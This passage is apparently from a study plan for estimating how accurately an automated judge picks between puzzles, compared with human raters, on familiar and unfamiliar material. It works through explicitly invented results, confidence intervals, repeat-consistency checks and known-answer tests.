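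The table gives invented results, with the majority of the five new raters as the standard and 95% intervals in parentheses.

| | Near half | Far half |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which judge and first rater disagree | 105 | 135 |
| New raters side with the judge in these | 42 | 54 |
| Agreed pairs sent to new raters | 65 of 195 | 55 of 165 |
| New raters make the same choice in these | 52 | 33 |
| Judge's estimated accuracy | 66% (59–73%) | 51% (43–59%) |
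| First raters' estimated accuracy | 73% (66–80%) | 60% (52–68%) |

The judge's accuracy in the near half is (42 + 3 × 52) / 300 = 66%. Without the factor of three, the follow-up sample would give 94 / 170 = 55%, because disagreements make up a larger share of the sample than of the near half.

The judge is 15 percentage points less accurate in the far half (interval 4 to 26), where its choices are indistinguishable from guessing. The first raters are also less accurate there, by 13 points. The judge trails them by 7 points in the near half (0 to 14) and 9 in the far half (1 to 17), so the gap isn't clearly wider in the far half. Most of the judge's drop reflects lower human agreement about unfamiliar puzzles.

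This plan takes 2,400 comparisons, plus 200 repeats. With only 50 pairs in each half, all judged by five people, the interval for the same 15-point drop would run from −4 to 34. The real intervals will be somewhat wider than those above if many puzzles descend from the same ancestor or the same people judge many pairs. Drawing at most one puzzle from each line of descent reduces the effect of shared ancestry.

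The raters can also mark any puzzle that deserves to be kept, regardless of which one they prefer. If other raters confirm that 30 of the 600 rejected puzzles in the sample deserve to be kept, then at least about 5% (3.5% to 7%) of the judge's rejections were wrong, or about 150 of all 3,000.

Suppose raters make the same choice in the hidden repeats for 85 of 100 near pairs and 65 of 100 far pairs, a difference of 20 points (95% interval 8 to 32). If the 35 changed answers among the far pairs split about evenly between the puzzle the judge chose and the one it rejected, the raters were probably unsure. If 26 of the 35 switch to the puzzle the judge rejected, which would rarely happen by chance, the raters have probably come to appreciate something that both they and the judge missed at first.

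In the tests with known answers, 95 correct responses out of 100 would give a 95% confidence interval of 89% to 98% for the judge's accuracy. Researchers should examine every failure, because a search can exploit even a rare one repeatedly. If they then change the judge's prompt or model, they need to test it on new puzzles, because the old ones influenced the change.
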